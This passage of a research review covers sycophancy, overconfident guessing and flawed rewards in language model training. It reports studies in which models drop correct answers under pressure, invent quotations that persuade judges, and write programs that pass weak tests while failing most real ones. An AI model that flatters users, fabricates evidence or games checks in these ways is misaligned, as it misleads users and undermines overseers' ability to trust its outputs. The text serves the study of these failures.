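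The rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, arguments and citations, so they gave models apparent reasons to change their answers. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, gave up 59% of its right answers, despite the finding that base models keep their answers under a bare objection. The scores also include changes that base models make without pressure. SmolLM3 gave up 65.9% of its right answers as a base model and 24.5% after midtraining, but SFT raised the figure again. Comparing later models only with the base model misses that rise.

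Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that generally made its answers more sycophantic when strengthened, and they measured how strongly the training examples activated it. SFT and preference data activated it about equally per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The number of examples is only a rough guide to influence, because SFT and preference tuning use different losses. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, so the preference data favoured sycophancy to some degree.

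*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* concludes instead that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B emerges at the DPO stage. Six other methods that train on contrasting answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 examples that seemed to promote sycophancy had little effect. The paper attributes the behaviour to transfer from the teacher model, even through examples unrelated to agreement. Much of OLMo 3's preference data came from models rather than human judges, so preference tuning can apparently add sycophancy even if no person rewarded agreement.

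The same possibility complicates the case against preference tuning. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, other companies' models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had gone through preference tuning. Human approval could therefore influence a model during SFT through the answers it learns to imitate.

### Warmth, user profiles and supplied misinformation

Training a model to sound warmer can make it agree with more false beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then used SFT to train five already tuned models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

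Across questions on general knowledge, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points). The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness. So the warm models were more sycophantic, but much of their extra error appeared even when the user gave no opinion.

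Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the rise in errors. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except in the smallest model. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, errors rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. Asking for warmth in the prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect. No human or AI judge rewarded agreement in this experiment, so imitating a friendly style was enough to increase errors.

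A similar pressure can come from an AI judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges told either to emphasise or to suppress values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, but the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect. Placing the user's profile directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models without any further training.

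Users can also pass on errors from elsewhere, for example by pasting in an unreliable document. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave models a paragraph supporting a wrong answer to a question they could otherwise answer. All four base models accepted the misinformation most often when it appeared in the assistant's turn. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5 accepted it most often when it came from the user in a separate message.

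This is a change in whose claims the models accept most readily. It doesn't by itself mean that tuning made them easier to mislead overall. The difference also shrank in most cases as the misinformation got longer. A warning in the system prompt helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but had no significant effect on the four open models.

### Whether newer models agree more

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, each from a user facing a decision and leaning toward one option. Newer models did not support the user's leaning more than older ones did, although Queen and Zou's retest found that praise had come to follow users' preferences more closely. First replies to decision problems may not reveal changes in flattery or in how models respond to repeated objections.

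In the main experiment, about 1,500 participants made decisions on tasks such as investing, forecasting and sharing money, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the chatbot than without it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

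When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the chatbot to be much more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, but they were no further apart than without a chat. Participants also rated that version as less useful and less enjoyable. Biased advice can evidently contain enough information to help, at least in short conversations about unfamiliar tasks. The study doesn't cover long relationships with a chatbot or people in distress.

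### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

A model trained never to back down would also keep its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four tuned models dropped a right answer when the user merely suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after receiving a note with relevant evidence.

Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers on average, while Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1%. The researchers then used DPO to train the models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this cut Llama 3.1's rate of giving in by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut its rate of justified correction by 53.7 points. Training Llama 3.1 to accept evidence raised its rate of justified correction on a set of mathematics problems by 15 points, but it also gave in more often,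 by 11.7 points.

The trade-off was common but not universal. In both Llama models and Gemma, resistance training reduced giving in on all four datasets but worsened at least one measure of justified correction on three of them, though sometimes by only a point or two. Llama 3.1 improved in both respects on questions about obscure facts. In Qwen3, the same training did not reduce giving in on any dataset. After training on both goals together, Llama 3.1 and Gemma improved in both respects on three of the four datasets, Llama 3.2 on two, and Qwen3 on one.

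Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components were involved in both kinds of change, which may explain why training against one often affects the other. All four models also corrected their mistakes less often, on average, when the researchers presented evidence as the user's own claim than when they presented the same evidence as a reference note. So a model can give in too easily to a user's unsupported objection and still undervalue the evidence that user provides.

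## Errors that human judges and test scores reward

Besides mistakenly rewarding agreement with the user, human judges overlook factual errors that take time or expertise to find, especially in answers that sound confident. Preference tuning can then make such answers more common. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models also give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

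### What judges overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different errors lower people's opinion of a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by tuned models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, so training a model on such scores would only weakly discourage them.

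Checking facts is also harder than spotting a refusal. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals but 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. General impressions seemed to influence them too. They marked an answer as less factual when it had been written for a different prompt, although this mismatch doesn't make its statements any less true.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgments may be biased,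 but only a large bias would produce that reversal.

Assertive answers also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may simply sound more assertive. The evidence that preference tuning makes models more assertive is weak. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality, but the models have different base models.

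Length and polish can mislead judges in the same way. In a study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

### How tuning made wrong answers more convincing

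Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training a model on rewards that share these weaknesses. In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and it chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a short program. For each task, they first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on good examples, then applied reinforcement learning.

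The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. A task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Their judges typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

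Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which version of the model had produced the output.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
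| Reading, general | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised the judges' approval by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, but barely changed how often the model was right. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in the difficulty of the model's mistakes can't easily explain that column's results.

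The model made up evidence in the reading task both before and after reinforcement learning. Before the training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model's arguments could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the judge cited those figures as a reason to agree.

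Reinforcement learning changed wrong programs in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test the judge wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for its predecessor. The newer programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied more on their few tests.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors judging the tuned model. In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead. It became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem.

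Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the figures don't show how often a careful reader would be misled. But giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not solve this, because the task-specific reward model was trained on data from people with no time limit, and it produced the largest rise in the judges' error rate.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

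A reward model adds mistakes of its own, since it only estimates what people would prefer. To test this for InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and used them to predict the fifth group's preferences. The predictions were right for 69.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were right for 72.4% of pairs when the contractors' rankings were in the training data.

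Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people. Two contractors chose the same answer about 73% of the time. A perfect prediction of the majority's choice would match an individual contractor 73% of the time if all disagreements came from pairs on which people split evenly, and 84% of the time if people were divided in the same proportion on every pair. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore between 3 and 14 points below the best possible result. Even a correct prediction of a preference can reward a false answer if the contractor was wrong about the facts.

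These mistakes matter more as training continues. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage at which a higher reward-model score goes with lower true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the score from one of these smaller models and tracked the score from the 6-billion-parameter model.

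The judge's score first rose and then fell, while the trained reward model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the judge's score followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

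where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty in the tuning objective). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best result comes at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the answers would be no better than before optimisation.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

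The fall in the judge's score suggests that optimisation favours kinds of answer that the reward model systematically overrates. With only random noise in the reward model, the judge's score should keep rising, but more slowly. For example, if the reward model's score is the judge's score plus independent noise, and the judge's score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point from the reward model brings half a point from the judge on average.

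DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao's experiment used a model as the judge, so it measured only the gap between a reward model and its judge. Wen's experiment shows the effect of the gap between judges and the truth. A more accurate reward model would match its judges more closely, including their mistakes.

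### Why guessing beats abstaining on most tests

Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and which version to release, so a test can influence a model even if nobody trains on it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, someone who guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers can expect about three points.

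In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards. Only WildBench, in which AI graders score replies on a 10-point scale, might give any credit for "I don't know". Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some problems, such as hallucinations.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If each wrong answer costs L points, a guess has an expected score of

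p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Scoring rules can also encourage false confidence in people. Wen and colleagues paid the students who judged programming answers $9 for a right verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A student who had no idea whether an answer was right could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by honestly answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn that the stated confidence levels aren't true probabilities.

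The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

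### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, because a model can't adjust to an unstated penalty. When the prompt stated that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so its earlier abstentions had mostly avoided wrong answers.

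In the main experiment, the researchers tested four leading models from late 2025 and earlier on all 4,326 questions. They tested each model with and without their consistency check, which makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the score without the check, then with it. A score of 100 means every answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
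|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 43, 52 | 71, 73 | 46, 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 5, 28 | 50, 51 | 18, 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 2, 21 | 49, 51 | 22, 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 7, 14 | 46, 47 | 14, 17 |

The check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other models. But when the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the check also reduced accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every score, though the accuracy gain came from a different procedure. Abstaining made no sense when answers were scored on accuracy, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

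Stating the penalty helped even without the check, with gains ranging from 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 20 for Grok 4. The models also abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. This fits the evidence that tuned models are overconfident.

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but the researchers didn't train any models under different rules. The claim that accuracy scores cause models to guess is therefore inferred from the incentive and from how developers use tests. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state how serious a mistake would be.

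### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of answering partially or abstaining. It is closer to a guessing rate, since it leaves out the questions the model got right.

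The guessing rates differ widely between leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model that guesses often doesn't necessarily give many wrong answers. The table combines the published figures for four models. Opus's accuracy, Fable's guessing rate, the shares of wrong answers and the last column are approximate values calculated from those figures.

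| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 | −29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has more factual knowledge. It scores highest if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, Argon scores highest, although the models might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

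Very small models can also have low rates. The model with the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' results, at 8%, has only 1.7 billion parameters. In OpenAI's 2025 article, Kalai and colleagues explain why a model needn't be capable to have a low rate. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

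The spread does show that abstention can change without a matching change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Google's change was even larger. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on an older set of questions. OpenAI's rate rose again between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models don't always guess less.

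But these results don't show what in training made the difference. They include no base models, and the developers haven't published matched versions that differ only in their rewards. Some of the spread comes from reasoning effort rather than training. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. Artificial Analysis counts AA-Omniscience towards its headline index, so scoring may be starting to encourage abstention. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's strong position on that index partly to fewer hallucinations.

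Companies' own figures can look very different. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI first put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2% and later at 2%. These figures don't contradict the 51%, because they come from different measures.

### What other rewards can correct

Training on automatically verified tasks can correct slips in arithmetic, logic and programming, but only if the check is thorough. In Wen's programming experiment, the reward came from two simple automatic tests, and the model learned to pass them without writing more correct programs. The benchmark's full set, with 34 tests per problem on average, would have caught many of the errors those two tests missed.

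Fact-checked rewards, which compare an answer with a reliable source, could cover subjects such as history and medicine. They should work against popular misconceptions, which reference works often correct, and against invented details on subjects the source covers. They could also penalise a summary that says the opposite of its source. In a control experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding truth made the model more accurate, which supports the general idea, but the researchers already had the answers. When Yang and colleagues rewarded right answers to factual questions, accuracy improved on Natural Questions but not on the more obscure SimpleQA.

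A reward that penalizes false claims also has to count useful information, since a model could otherwise avoid every false claim by saying nothing. One legal test in Artificial Analysis' collection does both. Work has to meet a list of requirements, and it gets no credit if it contains even one serious hallucination.

Rewards for calibrated answers address unjustified confidence. Suppose a model gives an answer with a stated confidence c. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the square of the difference between c and that result. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

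p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals the probability p that the answer is right, where it is p². The best policy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. Without the point for a right answer, a model could do just as well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Such rewards can teach a model to express doubt about a stranger's birthday, but they can't teach it the date. They also need an answer key, so an error in the key would train the model to be confident in a falsehood.

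AI assistance can help judges find errors that they would recognise if someone pointed them out, such as a quotation taken out of context or a program that fails on unusual inputs. Wen and colleagues list several forms of assistance, including AI-written criticism, extra test cases and debates between models, but note that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Assistance is less likely to catch a misconception that the judge and the assistant share. Kalai and colleagues point out that AI judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

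Wen and colleagues tested a possible alternative to a judge, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own tuned model, although it had identified flawed programs almost perfectly (an AUROC of 99.3%) from a model deliberately trained to write them.
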